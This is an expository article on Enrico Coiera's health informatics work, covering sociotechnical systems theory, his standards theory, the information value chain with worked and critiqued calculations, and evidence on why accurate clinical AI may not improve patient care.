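# Enrico Coiera on sociotechnical systems and the information value chain

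## Sociotechnical systems and Coiera's call for a design language

Enrico Coiera is a medically trained computer scientist who studies why health technologies succeed or fail. He earned a medical degree at the University of Sydney and then completed a doctorate in artificial intelligence in 1990. He spent almost a decade at Hewlett Packard's research laboratories in Britain, where he looked for ways to add AI to patient monitors. He later founded the Centre for Health Informatics at the University of New South Wales and moved with it to Macquarie University in 2014, according to Macquarie University's *Macquarie healthcare pioneer honoured for international leadership in AI and health informatics* (2025).

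Two of Coiera's theoretical ideas concern why software that works may not improve care. In 2007 he argued that researchers who study people and technology at work should help to design systems as well as criticise them. He also developed the information value chain, which traces the steps from using a system to a change in a patient's health. The 2007 argument starts from the idea of a sociotechnical system, which treats people, their work and organisation, and their technology as one system whose parts shape each other.

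### From coal mines to hospitals

Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London arrived at this notion around 1950 while studying British coal mines. The newly nationalised industry had mechanised, but productivity fell short of expectations. Absenteeism averaged 20 percent, and men were leaving for the factories. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Eric Trist (1981), one of the founders, recalled how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, came back from his old colliery in South Yorkshire with news of an unusual seam.

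In the Haighmoor seam, better roof control allowed a shorter coal face, and the miners worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. The area manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men had proposed how to staff it. Absence was low and output was high. Elsewhere, mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work into single tasks, each assigned to one man and coordinated by supervisors. Trist concluded that work around the same machine can be organised in more than one way, and that both economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the equipment and the people fit together.

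Trist, Higgin and colleagues later measured the difference in *Alternative Work Organizations*. They compared two longwall panels in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed one team, shared their pay equally and rotated jobs under a scheme they had devised. The conventional panel lost 20.0 percent of possible shifts to absence, and the single team lost 8.2 percent. Output reached 67 percent of estimated potential on the conventional panel and 95 percent on the other, without adjusting for the conventional panel's poorer haulage. The conventional panel produced less partly because its fillers, who shovelled the coal, left an average of 11 percent of it behind. Management paid the next group extra to clear it, so nobody objected. The panels differed in pay as well as organisation,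 so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Health informatics, the study of information and computing in health care, took up the idea in the late 1990s. Georgiou and Whetton (2010), in *Broadening the Socio-Technical Horizons of Health Informatics*, trace the interest to the limited success of many early systems. Developers had expected electronic health records to be no harder to build than any other organisation's records. Rooksby and Baxter explain in *Health and Social Care* that the difficulty lay in the complicated ways people practise and organise care. Hospitals were also introducing computerised ordering and clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. Clinicians made little use of some of these systems, and others caused new kinds of error.

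Joan Ash, Marc Berg and Coiera described such errors in a 2004 paper on the unintended consequences of health information technology. One was the juxtaposition error, in which a clinician selects the wrong item because it sits next to the right one on the screen. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, lists several flaws that invite wrong selections, among them rows set too close together and a screen at sitting height for a user who is standing. Long lists also cause trouble. Fierce Healthcare reported a case from Robert Wears, a professor of emergency medicine, in which an intern new to the ordering system chose "CT Abdomen and Pelvis with contrast". She wanted only oral contrast, a dye the patient drinks, but the item also included an injected dye, and the patient developed signs of kidney damage. Wears attributed this to a gap between "work-as-imagined" by designers and "work-as-done"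 on the ward.

Coiera, Ash and Berg returned to the subject in *The Unintended Consequences of Health Information Technology Revisited* (2016). By then researchers had classified the causes of unintended consequences in detail, but they still had little idea how often these occurred or how much harm followed, because most studies relied on incident reports and patient charts. Figures from Columbia University Irving Medical Center show how much incident reports can miss. In one study, staff voluntarily reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital in a year. An automated count of orders that clinicians withdrew and re-entered for another patient found more than 5,000 at one large institution. The clinicians caught these errors themselves, so the count measures near misses, not injuries.

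The 2016 review also found that identical systems had produced different outcomes in different organisations. Its references include a 2005 study by Han and colleagues that reported higher mortality after a commercial ordering system was introduced in paediatric care, a 2006 study by Del Beccaro and colleagues that found no such association, and a 2010 study by Longhurst and colleagues that reported lower mortality. Coiera and his co-authors expected unintended consequences to persist, and urged health services to build robust ways of detecting and managing them.

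### The 2007 argument

In 2004, Coiera called for health care to embrace sociotechnical design as a science. In *Putting the technical back into socio-technical systems research*, Coiera (2007) granted that sociotechnical analysis is a powerful way to explain why many information systems perform poorly and why people reject or neglect them. But he argued that the research must also help create better systems. For that, he held, researchers need a formal design language to turn what they learn about work into specifications that engineers can build from. They must get "technical" about what they mean and what they want from a design. They must also work alongside technologists, and shape the surrounding processes, organisations and cultures together with the technology.

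Coiera complained in the article that much of the existing literature sought to "explain what people do when they are using technology" (quoted in Whetton and Georgiou, 2010, *Conceptual Challenges for Advancing the Socio-Technical Underpinnings of Health Informatics*).

The CT order illustrates how such a language would have to turn fieldwork observations into software requirements. A fieldworker might report that interns on a busy ward order scans in a hurry and trust the names on the list. A programmer needs something more specific to build from, such as a requirement that the screen show every component of a bundled order before the clinician signs it. A tester can then check whether the screen does this.

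Ordinary English was enough for that requirement, however, and this is where the argument is most open to doubt. Research may need to inform design without needing a formal language to do so. A formal language would need some other justification, such as ensuring that two research teams mean the same thing by "workaround", or letting a machine find conflicting requirements.

Davis, Challenger and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking*, made a similar appeal but used much simpler tools. They asked whether it is enough "to just be wise after the event", and urged their colleagues to predict problems and design systems. They sort the facts about an organisation under six linked headings (goals, people, infrastructure, technology, culture, and processes) and look for problems in how these interact. They point to the English health service's national IT programme. Sociotechnical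 researchers warned that clinicians had too little part in it and that its managers had neglected the redesign of roles and work processes, and official reviews confirmed both problems. This suggests that informal analysis can guide a design if anyone acts on it. However, one of the four authors had co-written one of the warnings, and it is hard to judge how well such analysis predicts problems without also counting the incorrect predictions.

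Coiera ended by arguing that design is itself a sociotechnical process, and that understanding the decision to design may one day allow researchers to "stop designing for people" and create systems that "sustainably design themselves". The Haighmoor miners had done a little of this when they worked out their own staffing around a new technical layout. Davis and colleagues use an older term, design incompletion, for the need to keep reviewing and revising a design. Coiera's idea goes further because the system would revise itself, without an outside designer.

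### What a specification leaves out

Some clinical work is fairly easy to express in formal notation. *HL7-FHIR-Based ContSys Formal Ontology for Enabling Continuity of Care Data Interoperability* describes using an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary of things and the relations between them, to record professional roles, locations and the technologies in use. In the approach from *Modeling digital health systems to foster interoperability*, domain experts first define the concepts and requirements, and designers then translate them into software components. It is much harder to write down why an experienced nurse departs from the procedure on a difficult night shift. One of the principles Trist identified at the Haighmoor seam was that the discretionary part of a job mattered more than the prescribed part, but specifications mostly cover the prescribed part.

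Papoutsi, Wherton and colleagues (2020) followed three British projects in which patients or staff helped to design a service, and interviewed 158 people for *Putting the social back into sociotechnical*. In an epilepsy project, a small group of patients and enthusiastic clinicians shaped a seizure-detection device and app around one clinic, and the result proved hard to spread. In a heart failure project, patients helped to produce a usable portal, but the designers paid less attention to how staff worked, and uptake varied between sites. Video consultations in Scotland did spread. There the team redesigned clinical and administrative routines along with the technology, and kept adjusting both. The projects differed in much besides design method, however, as the Scottish team began with mature software and had government backing. They still bear on Coiera's proposal for a formal design language.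 In Scotland, patients' comments led the team to replace an online entry point that people navigated alone with one where a human receptionist helped them. A formal language could have recorded this requirement, but only after patients had identified the need.

The founders of the sociotechnical approach would also have worried about who does the designing. They wanted to improve working life, and they saw employees as complementary to technology, not subordinate to it. Whetton and Georgiou found that these values had faded by the time health informatics adopted the approach. Researchers wrote about staff mainly as a source of resistance to overcome. In one inventory of evaluation studies that they cite, 83 percent focused on quantitative methods and 5 percent used qualitative ones. If they are right, the field already had plenty of the technical, and Coiera's title is wrong to imply that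 it was missing.

A notation that only engineers can read would make this worse. But formality can also protect workers, because a vendor can ignore a fieldworker's report more easily than a requirement in a signed contract. A specification doesn't have to freeze the work, either. John Rooksby observes in the *Socio Technical Systems Engineering Handbook* that development teams treat even a bulky contract as a living document, which they argue over and modify as they go. A design language is compatible with participation if workers can help write the specification and reopen it later.

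### Engineers who tried

The handbook comes out of a long attempt to make the sociotechnical approach usable in design. In the early 1990s, Ian Sommerville's software engineers and John Hughes's sociologists at Lancaster University together studied air traffic controllers at work and used what they saw to inform the requirements for new systems. Their successors call the field sociotechnical systems engineering, a set of methods that help engineers take social issues into account when they buy, specify and design systems.

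Gordon Baxter, who wrote the handbook's opening chapter, shares Coiera's complaint. He writes that many older methods analyzed finished systems but offered little support for building a successful one. He adds that researchers lack consistent terms, even for what counts as a sociotechnical system, and have not agreed on criteria for success. Both gaps would hinder any formal design language. However, ETHICS, which Enid Mumford developed in the early 1980s, did address design. It starts with a diagnosis of both efficiency and job satisfaction. The designers then set objectives for each, choose the strategy that best meets both, and evaluate the system once it has settled in.

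The engineers differ from Coiera on formality. The handbook's introduction describes their field as relying on judgement and creativity, and as impossible to reduce to a standard set of processes. Health informatics has its own frameworks, but these are not design languages either. Sittig and Singh's has eight dimensions, ranging from hardware and clinical content to workflow and outside regulation. *Sociotechnical Cross-Country Analysis of Contextual Factors That Impact Patients’ Access* applies it to online health records in four European countries. Evaluators can use the framework to decide what to examine, but engineers still have to work out what to build.

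### The Standard Problem

Coiera came closer to a formal theory in *The Standard Problem* (Coiera, 2023), an article about information standards, such as the agreed formats in which hospitals exchange records. He does not cite the 2007 paper there, so readers have to draw the connection themselves. The article starts from the idea that any two parties who cooperate need a common model of how to interact. A standard is a common model that they agree on in advance. Coiera's central conjecture is that in an open and changing system nobody can create a single, definitive standard that lasts. The conjecture is testable in principle, because a standard that went a reasonable period without updates, variants or rivals would count against it. The bayonet light-bulb socket, patented around 1870, had Edison's screw socket as a competitor within about 12 years. The test depends on what counts as a "reasonable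 period", which Coiera suggests estimating from comparable standards.

Because standards and practice gradually diverge, people have to do what Coiera calls fitting work. They adjust the task, the local version of the standard or the standard itself. A clinician who overrides a decision support system's recommendation to suit an unusual patient is doing fitting work, and designers can learn from the override what the standard missed. This partly answers the objection about tacit knowledge, since local departures are expected under the theory and treated as information.

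Coiera then considers where the fitting should happen. Under universal conformance, everyone uses the same standard, which suits stable and uniform tasks. Under mediated conformance, an adaptor translates between standards. Under localised conformance, the parties adapt to each other as they work, which suits varied and fast-changing tasks. The best mix minimises the total resources needed for standardising and fitting. For example, two software agents with different medical vocabularies could label a shared set of cases to agree on a translation between their terms. This is about as close as the article comes to describing systems that design themselves. Coiera adds that a fully adaptive standard would require no prior agreement and would no longer be a standard.

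He also proposes technomarkers, numbers that help to decide whether a standard suits a given task, much as a blood test helps to decide whether a patient has a disease. For example, a hospital could use the frequency with which it gives a drug as the marker, sending common drugs through the standard workflow and handling rare ones differently. It could test various cut-offs on tasks that experts have already labelled as suitable or unsuitable, to find the one that sorts them best.

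Coiera judges results by comparing a local version of a standard with a reference version. Intrinsic fitness (IF) is the performance they share, additional fitness (AF) is what the local version gains, and missing fitness (MF) is what it loses. The net change is AF − MF, while fidelity to the reference is IF − (AF + MF). Suppose both versions succeed on the same 70 tasks, the local one succeeds on 20 more, and it fails on 5 that the reference would complete. The net gain is 15 tasks, but fidelity is only 45. Fidelity would have been higher without the local improvements, so a hospital can do better by conforming less. Coiera suggests reading these quantities from areas under the two performance curves. But if the curves are ordinary probability distributions, each encloses an area of 1, so the parts outside the overlap are equal and the net change is always zero. The measures therefore need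 counts of tasks, or curves on some other scale.

The theory has defined terms, a conjecture that evidence could refute, and a rule for deciding how much to fix in advance. It still lacks a way to translate a fieldworker's observations into an engineer's specification, which Coiera wanted in 2007. Its cost curves are conceptual and not based on measured costs. Coiera discloses that he co-founded a company that maps between information standards, a service the theory recommends.

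Coiera also defines the fitness of a standard for a task as an expected utility, F = v × p, where v is the value of completing the task and p is the probability of doing so. The Tavistock researchers counted a miner's working life as an outcome alongside tonnage, but F reflects such an outcome only if whoever chooses v includes it.

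## The information value chain and its arithmetic

Coiera used expected utility to trace the effects of clinical software before he applied it to standards. He presented the idea in his 2015 textbook, *Guide to Health Informatics*, and worked through it with examples in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019). His information value chain has five steps: a user interacts with a system, the user receives information, a decision changes, the process of care changes, and the patient's outcome changes.

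### From a test result to a patient's health

In Coiera's example, a clinician opens a patient's electronic record to look at the laboratory results. Opening the record is the interaction. She learns something new from only one of the results, which is the information received. Suppose it shows that the patient's kidneys are clearing a drug too slowly. She decides to replace the drug, which is the changed decision, and the patient starts taking a different one, which is the altered process of care. The patient may then get better, get worse or notice no difference. Coiera counts harm as a changed outcome too.

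The sequence can stop at any step. The clinician may overlook the result, or see it and judge the current dose acceptable. The pharmacy may not stock the new drug, or the patient might have recovered on the old one anyway. Each step therefore happens less often than the one before it. Clinicians read records far more often than they change a decision because of what they read, and they change decisions more often than those changes measurably benefit patients.

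Rarer events in the chain are usually worth more. Making a medication alert easier to use is worth less than preventing an unsafe prescription, which is worth less than preventing an injury. Coiera allows for exceptions. Saving staff time at the first step may be worth a great deal where staff are scarce and expensive.

Claude Shannon's information theory measures information by how unexpected the data are. For Coiera, new information has value only if someone can also act on it and the action affects health or quality of life, so a result that changes no decision is worth nothing. A patient might still value a reassuring result for its own sake, and an evaluator who agreed would have to count the relief as an outcome.

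### Telehealth and the choice of step

Coiera asks whether a telehealth system has failed if patients like it and use it heavily but their health doesn't improve and they don't live longer. He thinks the answer depends on the system's purpose. If face-to-face care is already good and the aim is to save patients a journey, video calls only need to be clinically no worse than face-to-face visits. The system then succeeds if it reduces those visits at a reasonable cost, including the cost of the system itself.

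Abimbola, Keelan and colleagues (2019), in *The medium, the message and the measure*, applied this reasoning to video consultations. Some of them worked for an organisation that wanted insurers to pay for video services to children in rural Australia. They argue that if doctor and patient exchange the same information by video as in person, the value of video for clinical outcomes tends towards zero, and the gain lies in the first step of the chain, in travel, time and satisfaction. Many trials obscure this because they compare a remote service with no such service, which tests the service rather than the video link.

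Families save on travel while the health system pays for the equipment, so the value of the first step depends on whose costs the evaluator counts. Easier access may also bring in people who would otherwise have had no care, rather than a good face-to-face consultation, and their health could well improve.

### Summary records that few clinicians open

The opposite mistake is to treat success at an early step as proof of benefit at a later one. Coiera imagines a government that builds a summary health record for every citizen and declares success because the records exist and new data arrive every month. Those figures measure the supply of data, but they don't show whether any clinician has taken even the first step in the chain, which is to look at a record.

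Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, reviewed 22 studies of shared records in emergency and other unplanned care. In England, 80 percent of 51 million people had a record, and each GP accessed records an average of 3.2 times per month. In Scotland, where 99 percent of 5.1 million people had one, the average was 46 times per month. One English evaluation from 2010 found that clinicians in out-of-hours and walk-in centres opened a summary record in 4 percent of all encounters, and in 21 percent of those where a record existed. Dividing 4 by 21 suggests that only about a fifth of the patients had a record to open, so clinicians' habits were only part of the problem.

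Even heavy use would not have shown that the record improved care. In a survey, Scottish clinicians said the record changed how they managed the patient in 20 percent of accesses. If that share held for all 230,000 monthly accesses, the record would have changed about 46,000 decisions a month, but nobody counted how many of those changes helped. In one American emergency department, access to shared data led to 52 percent fewer laboratory tests and 36 percent fewer radiology examinations per patient, but the researchers did not check whether patients had needed the tests that were not done. Bowden and Coiera found no study that measured the effect on the quality or safety of care, and no prospective controlled trial. They concluded that benefit is unlikely without healthy rates of use, but that use does not guarantee it.

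### Putting a number on information

Coiera takes the arithmetic from decision theory. A utility is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much someone prefers an outcome. Researchers can measure it with a rating scale, or by asking patients how much of their lifespan they would give up for better health. The expected utility of an outcome is its utility multiplied by its probability, e = p × u. When an option has several possible outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of these products. The value of information is the expected utility of one option minus that of another.

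Coiera illustrates this with a clinician who may or may not find a new genetic test result in a patient's record. The result would help her choose between two drugs. She has a 0.4 chance of finding it, and finding it has a utility of 0.9, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. She has a 0.6 chance of not finding it. Proceeding without it has a utility of only 0.1, because the drug may well not work, and this gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Coiera subtracts the second product from the first and arrives at 0.30. (The chapter misprints the 0.06 as 0.6 in the final line, which would make the answer negative.)

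Decision theorists usually define the value of information differently. Ronald Howard's 1966 definition, which Coiera cites, compares deciding with the information to deciding without it. In an example from UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia teaching site, knowing the result of a match in advance is worth the most that a bettor would pay a fortune teller for it. Coiera's 0.36 and 0.06 instead both belong to a single option, looking in the record, which may or may not turn up the result.

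Coiera's numbers can be used to compare looking with not looking, though he doesn't make this comparison himself. Looking has an expected utility of 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. If the clinician doesn't look, she proceeds without the result, which has a utility of 0.1. The value of looking is 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32, assuming that looking itself has no disutility.

The two answers are close only by coincidence. Suppose the chance of finding the result is 0.05. Coiera's method gives 0.045 − 0.095 = −0.05, and the standard method gives 0.14 − 0.10 = +0.04. With these utilities, his answer is negative whenever the chance of finding the result is below 10 percent. Coiera does allow for negative values when gathering information harms the patient, as an invasive test can, but the example includes no such harm. A hospital that copied the method could conclude that it should remove a free and useful feature because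 clinicians seldom find anything there.

The method also conflicts with Coiera's own rule that information has no value if it changes nothing. Suppose the patient's utility is 0.9 with or without the test result. The result's value should then be zero, as it is under the standard method, but Coiera's subtraction gives 0.36 − 0.54 = −0.18.

The error is in the example, not the theory. Earlier in the chapter, Coiera defines the value of information in words as the difference between making a new decision and keeping things as they are. Abimbola and colleagues read his formula this way, and anyone who follows the verbal definition will get the standard answer.

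### A performance report that changed nothing

Coiera extends the calculation to a whole chain with "path expected utility", the utility of a step multiplied by the probabilities of all the steps up to and including it. He gives every step its own utility, whereas an ordinary decision tree gives one only to the final outcome, because a system might be meant to stop before the last step, as a record without decision support does.

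A technology's value profile is the pattern of its expected utility across the steps. In Coiera's hypothetical profiles, video consultation has its main value at the interaction, electronic records in capturing information, care pathways in the process of care, and decision support in decisions and outcomes. A technology that adds value at a late step may reduce value at an early one, as when an electronic record takes longer to fill in than a paper one did.

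His worked example is audit and feedback, in which clinical teams receive regular reports on how they perform against a set of quality indicators. In Dutch cardiac rehabilitation centres, teams received web-based reports, chose indicators to improve and wrote action plans. *Effect of a web-based audit and feedback intervention with outreach visits* (Gude, van Engen-Verheul and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of this scheme in 18 centres with 14,847 patients. Some centres received reports on psychosocial rehabilitation and the others on physical rehabilitation, so each group served as the other's control. The reports had no effect on any of the 11 care processes or six patient outcomes.

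Coiera's figures for the chain are as follows.

| Step | Events | Probability of this step, given the one before | Utility | Path expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1,000 indicators in the reports | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Information received | 614 flagged as poor | 0.61 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Decision changed | 379 chosen for action | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Care process altered | 31 acted on | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.028 |
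| Outcome changed | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The fourth path value, for example, is 0.92 × 1.0 × 0.61 × 0.62 × 0.08 = 0.028. Coiera concludes that the reports were informative and the planned changes worthwhile, but that the teams could not turn their plans into action. He thinks the teams needed more resources and leadership, and that a better tool would not have changed the outcome.

The 614, the 379 and the 31 are measurements that the researchers took from the web system's own database. The case first appeared, with these three numbers, in a 2016 paper by Gude, van der Veer and colleagues, including Coiera, in *Optimizing Digital Health Informatics*. The 1,000 and the five utilities are best read as illustrations, because they are not in that paper, which describes calculating expected utility as a next step.

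The final zero reflects the trial's finding of no average improvement and isn't a count either, so some of the 31 completed actions may still have helped patients. The 614 is also somewhat uncertain. Gude and colleagues write that half of the indicators below the benchmark led to no plan, but 379 out of 614 would leave only 38 percent without one.

The falling path values prove little by themselves. Each step multiplies in another probability, which can't exceed 1, so the product of the probabilities can only fall or stay level. Even a good system would show declining path values unless the utilities rose fast enough to offset this. In the table, utility rises only from 0.8 for opening a report to 0.95 for a changed outcome, which seems at odds with Coiera's view that later events are usually worth much more. If opening a report had a utility of 0.01, the path value would rise from 0.01 at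 the first step to 0.028 at the fourth.

The diagnosis therefore rests on a single transition, from 379 plans to 31 completed actions. About three in five events passed each of the two earlier transitions, but only one in twelve passed this one. The drop is clear without utilities, and the 2016 paper had already reported that teams often failed to complete what they planned. In the trial, Gude and colleagues counted goals instead of indicators and found that teams achieved 49 of 233, or 21 percent. The loss is smaller by that count, but teams still did not achieve most of their goals.

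### Would a better tool have helped?

The trial gives Coiera's explanation some support. The researchers describe insurers' budget ceilings, managers with competing interests, and poor attendance by cardiologists and managers at the teams' planning meetings. But they also thought the tool could do more, and suggested adding ready-made materials to help teams act.

Several of the same researchers then tried this in a randomised trial of 21 Dutch intensive care units (Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox*). Every unit received an online dashboard on its pain management, with a blank form for an action plan. Ten units also received a toolbox that listed likely obstacles and suggested actions, with supporting materials. The researchers divided each patient's stay into eight-hour shifts and measured the share of shifts with adequate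 pain management. Over six months, this share rose by 14.8 percentage points in the units with the toolbox and by 4.8 points in the others.

So a better tool can change care, and Coiera's claim is too strong if it covers every step. The toolbox units started lower, though, at 60 percent against 69, and had more room to improve. Both groups completed about 63 percent of the actions they planned, so the toolbox did not make staff better at carrying out their plans. In Coiera's terms, it improved their decisions, since units with the toolbox planned workflow changes more often, while the others tended to make announcements at staff meetings.

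The results support his claim better for the last step. Staff in both groups measured pain more often, but the share of shifts with acceptable pain scores did not significantly improve in either. The researchers suspected that units would have needed more time, money or staff, or a change of culture, to go further.

### What a straight chain leaves out

Coiera concedes that his theory does not explain in detail why a step fails. An evaluator can use the chain to find which step failed, but needs another method to explain why. For the rehabilitation teams, part of the explanation came from an experiment in which the researchers showed staff sample reports and asked about their choices. Gude and Peek (2019) report in *Control Theory to Design and Evaluate Audit and Feedback Interventions* that some staff disagreed with the benchmark, some thought improvement was unfeasible, and some did not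 regard the indicator as an essential part of good care.

He also concedes that evaluators must measure utility again at every step. Earlier steps influence the value of later ones, but the patients, users and circumstances differ from step to step, and nobody knows a formula for deriving one value from another. This makes the full calculation laborious, because software can log clicks and orders but someone has to ask people what each step is worth to them. Coiera accepts rough estimates where the steps differ widely, and for many evaluations the counts alone may be enough.

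Coiera's chain runs in one direction, a point he discusses less. Gude and Peek analyse the rehabilitation case as a feedback loop, like a thermostat that compares the room's temperature with its setting and switches on the heating. A team that sees a gap between its performance and the target may work to close it, but it may also lower the target, question the data or give up. The process starts again when the next report arrives some months later.

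Experience at the end of the chain can therefore change what happens at the beginning. A clinician who has dismissed ten useless alerts may not read the eleventh. Bowden and Coiera describe a similar problem with shared records, which clinicians have little reason to open if they expect to find nothing useful. Someone who examined only a single pass down the chain would see a problem with the interaction, although the cause is the results of earlier interactions.

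Repetition also affects the counts in the audit example. Teams often chose an indicator again because they had not finished the work on it, and the odds of choosing an indicator were about ten times as high if the team had chosen it in the previous round. The totals come from 50 successive reports on the same 18 indicators, so they probably include many repeats. A team that chose an indicator in four rounds and completed the work in the last would add four decisions and one action to the totals, which is a success rate of 25 percent even though the team finished the work.

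## Why accurate AI may not improve care

In *The Last Mile* (2019), Coiera applied the value chain to artificial intelligence and divided the development of a machine learning system into three stages. In the first mile, developers collect, label and clean data. In the middle mile, they build an algorithm from the data and test its accuracy on a task. In the last mile, they put the algorithm into real care and test its effect there. Much medical AI research stopped at the middle mile, after showing that software could interpret an image or suggest a diagnosis. Coiera held that such success is necessary but not sufficient for better health, because an algorithm has no effect until someone connects it to the way people work.

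Coiera's example is software that reads thyroid scans for cancer at least as well as humans do. Doctors already find many thyroid cancers that would never have caused harm, and treat too many of them aggressively. A more sensitive detector could lead to more operations without helping patients live longer. Coiera argues that patients need gentler and more nuanced management instead. AI might still help provide that if its task were to identify which cancers doctors can safely leave alone, rather than to detect more of them.

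### Three problems of the last mile

Coiera's first concern is measurement. Many diagnostic algorithms give each patient a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a patient counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of sick patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one.

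A clinic uses only a small part of that curve, so the total area can mislead. Suppose algorithm A has an AUC of 0.83 and algorithm B has 0.75, and the clinic can handle false alarms in at most 10 percent of healthy patients. At that limit, A might catch 35 percent of cancers and B 60 percent, because A's advantage lies at cut-offs that produce too many false alarms for the clinic. Even a well-chosen accuracy figure describes only the software, and Coiera wants evaluators to also measure how the software affects people and processes.

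An algorithm's performance also depends on the patients in its training data, and it can fall in a population where the disease is rarer or follows a different course. Even a single hospital's patients change with the seasons, during outbreaks and as the community ages. Developers may therefore have to recalibrate the algorithm, adjusting its scores so that, for example, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30 percent risk have the event.

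A model that improves care can appear to become less accurate. Suppose it predicts a 30 percent risk of death for each of 100 patients, and clinicians respond with treatment that halves the deaths. Then 15 patients die instead of 30, and an analyst who saw only the death records would conclude that the model overestimates risk. If developers retrained the model on those records, similar patients would get lower scores, and clinicians might withhold the treatment that had saved lives. To tell this effect from a real loss of accuracy, the analyst has to know which patients received treatment because of the model.

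Coiera's third problem is local context. Every organisation has its own network of people, processes and technologies, and a new tool fits some networks better than others. In *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026) followed a chatbot that let staff at a 2,000-bed hospital in Southeast Asia look up rosters, drug information and guidelines on their phones. In an emergency department pilot, it cut the time to find roster information from 2–3 minutes to 5–10 seconds.

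The hospital launched the chatbot more widely in December 2023. Senior physicians received the first licences but rarely used them because they could find the same information on their office computers. When the project team then gave licences to junior doctors and nurses, queries rose fourfold. But the hospital replaced its roster system with an app that could not connect to the chatbot, which cut off the information users looked up most. New approval rules slowed other updates, and some departments switched to a shared folder system that did much the same job. The hospital closed the chatbot in February 2025. Yeow and colleagues attribute the closure to a growing mismatch between the software and the hospital, which no one could have predicted by testing the chatbot's answers in 2021.

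### Building AI where clinicians will use it

Coiera wants AI developers to work as software engineers already do, giving users early versions and revising them repeatedly. They would adjust the data, the algorithm and the workflow together, in the place where clinicians will use the result, instead of working through them once in sequence. They also have to decide how much to tailor locally and how much general technology to reuse.

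Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked on a tool called AI Consult in roughly this way. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool developed. In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to get advice from a language model. The second version checks their notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before they can continue.

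Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it awkward to change them. The team moved the check to the moment when a clinician finishes a section of the record. It also relaxed the rule for incomplete patient histories, which had set off too many red alerts. The language model was OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, so the local work was setting its instructions, timing and thresholds.

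### A person, a machine or both

Someone also has to decide whether a machine should do the task at all. In his chapter on the value chain, Coiera proposes calculating the expected utility of each step for a person and for a machine. Suppose spotting an abnormal result has a utility of 0.9, and software spots it 95 percent of the time and a busy clinician 70 percent. The expected utilities are about 0.86 and 0.63, which favours automation. The clinician might have the higher expected utility when deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery, and other steps may suit a person and a machine working together. The answer depends on the task, the software, the user and the setting, so a hospital cannot simply adopt the answer another hospital reached.

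*Effects of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems on decision-making*, by Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, summarises a Chinese trial of software for childhood cataract. The software was right in 87 percent of diagnoses and 71 percent of treatment recommendations, and experts did better on both. However, it delivered a diagnosis in 2.8 minutes, compared with 8.5 for the experts. If an expert is in the building, saving about six minutes doesn't seem worth the loss of accuracy. For a child with no access to a specialist, the software should be compared with the care the child would otherwise get, so it can be worth using even if it doesn't match the best clinicians.

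Testing a clinician and an AI separately cannot show how well they will perform together, so their joint performance needs to be measured too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly protect them from this effect.

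### The evidence, step by step

In their 2023 scoping review, Susanto and colleagues used the value chain to sort evaluations of machine learning decision support. They searched for studies published from January 2016 to April 2021 and found 32 in clinical settings. Nine of these were randomised trials according to the review's text, but ten according to its table. Eight studies measured effects on decisions, ten on the delivery of care and twelve on patient outcomes, with mixed results. None examined patterns of use, so the review offers little evidence about the first step of the chain.

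The twelve "outcome" studies also include eight that did not measure patients' health. Five measured how many precancerous growths doctors found or missed during colonoscopy, two measured radiotherapy doses, and one counted new diagnoses of a weak heart. Finding more growths may prevent cancer, but the thyroid example is a reason to check whether it does. Of the other four studies, one measured blood pressure and three tested whether sepsis alerts affected deaths or length of stay. Two of the sepsis studies, one of them a randomised trial, reported fewer deaths, and the third found no significant effect.

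*Automation in Contemporary Clinical Information Systems* (Magrabi, Lyell and Coiera, 2023) surveyed 62 studies from 2021 and 2022. Forty-one focused on decisions, and only four were randomised trials. In one study, software alerted radiologists to suspected blood clots in the lungs. It detected 80 percent of cases and correctly cleared 95 percent of patients without clots. But nine months after its introduction, radiologists were not communicating reports faster, and patients were not moving through the department sooner.

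Research on language models has grown quickly, but few of the studies are trials. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical studies of these models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Penda's clinics are unusual because researchers there have measured several steps of the information value chain.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied the push-button version of AI Consult. Clinicians used it in 47 percent of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of the consultations in which clinicians used the tool, and judged that it offered new insights about management in 99 percent of them. Yet in 62 percent, clinicians changed nothing in their notes. If that sample is typical, the tool led to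 changes in about 175 of every 1,000 consultations. In more than half of the others, clinicians never pressed the button, and in most of the rest, they read the advice but left their notes unchanged.

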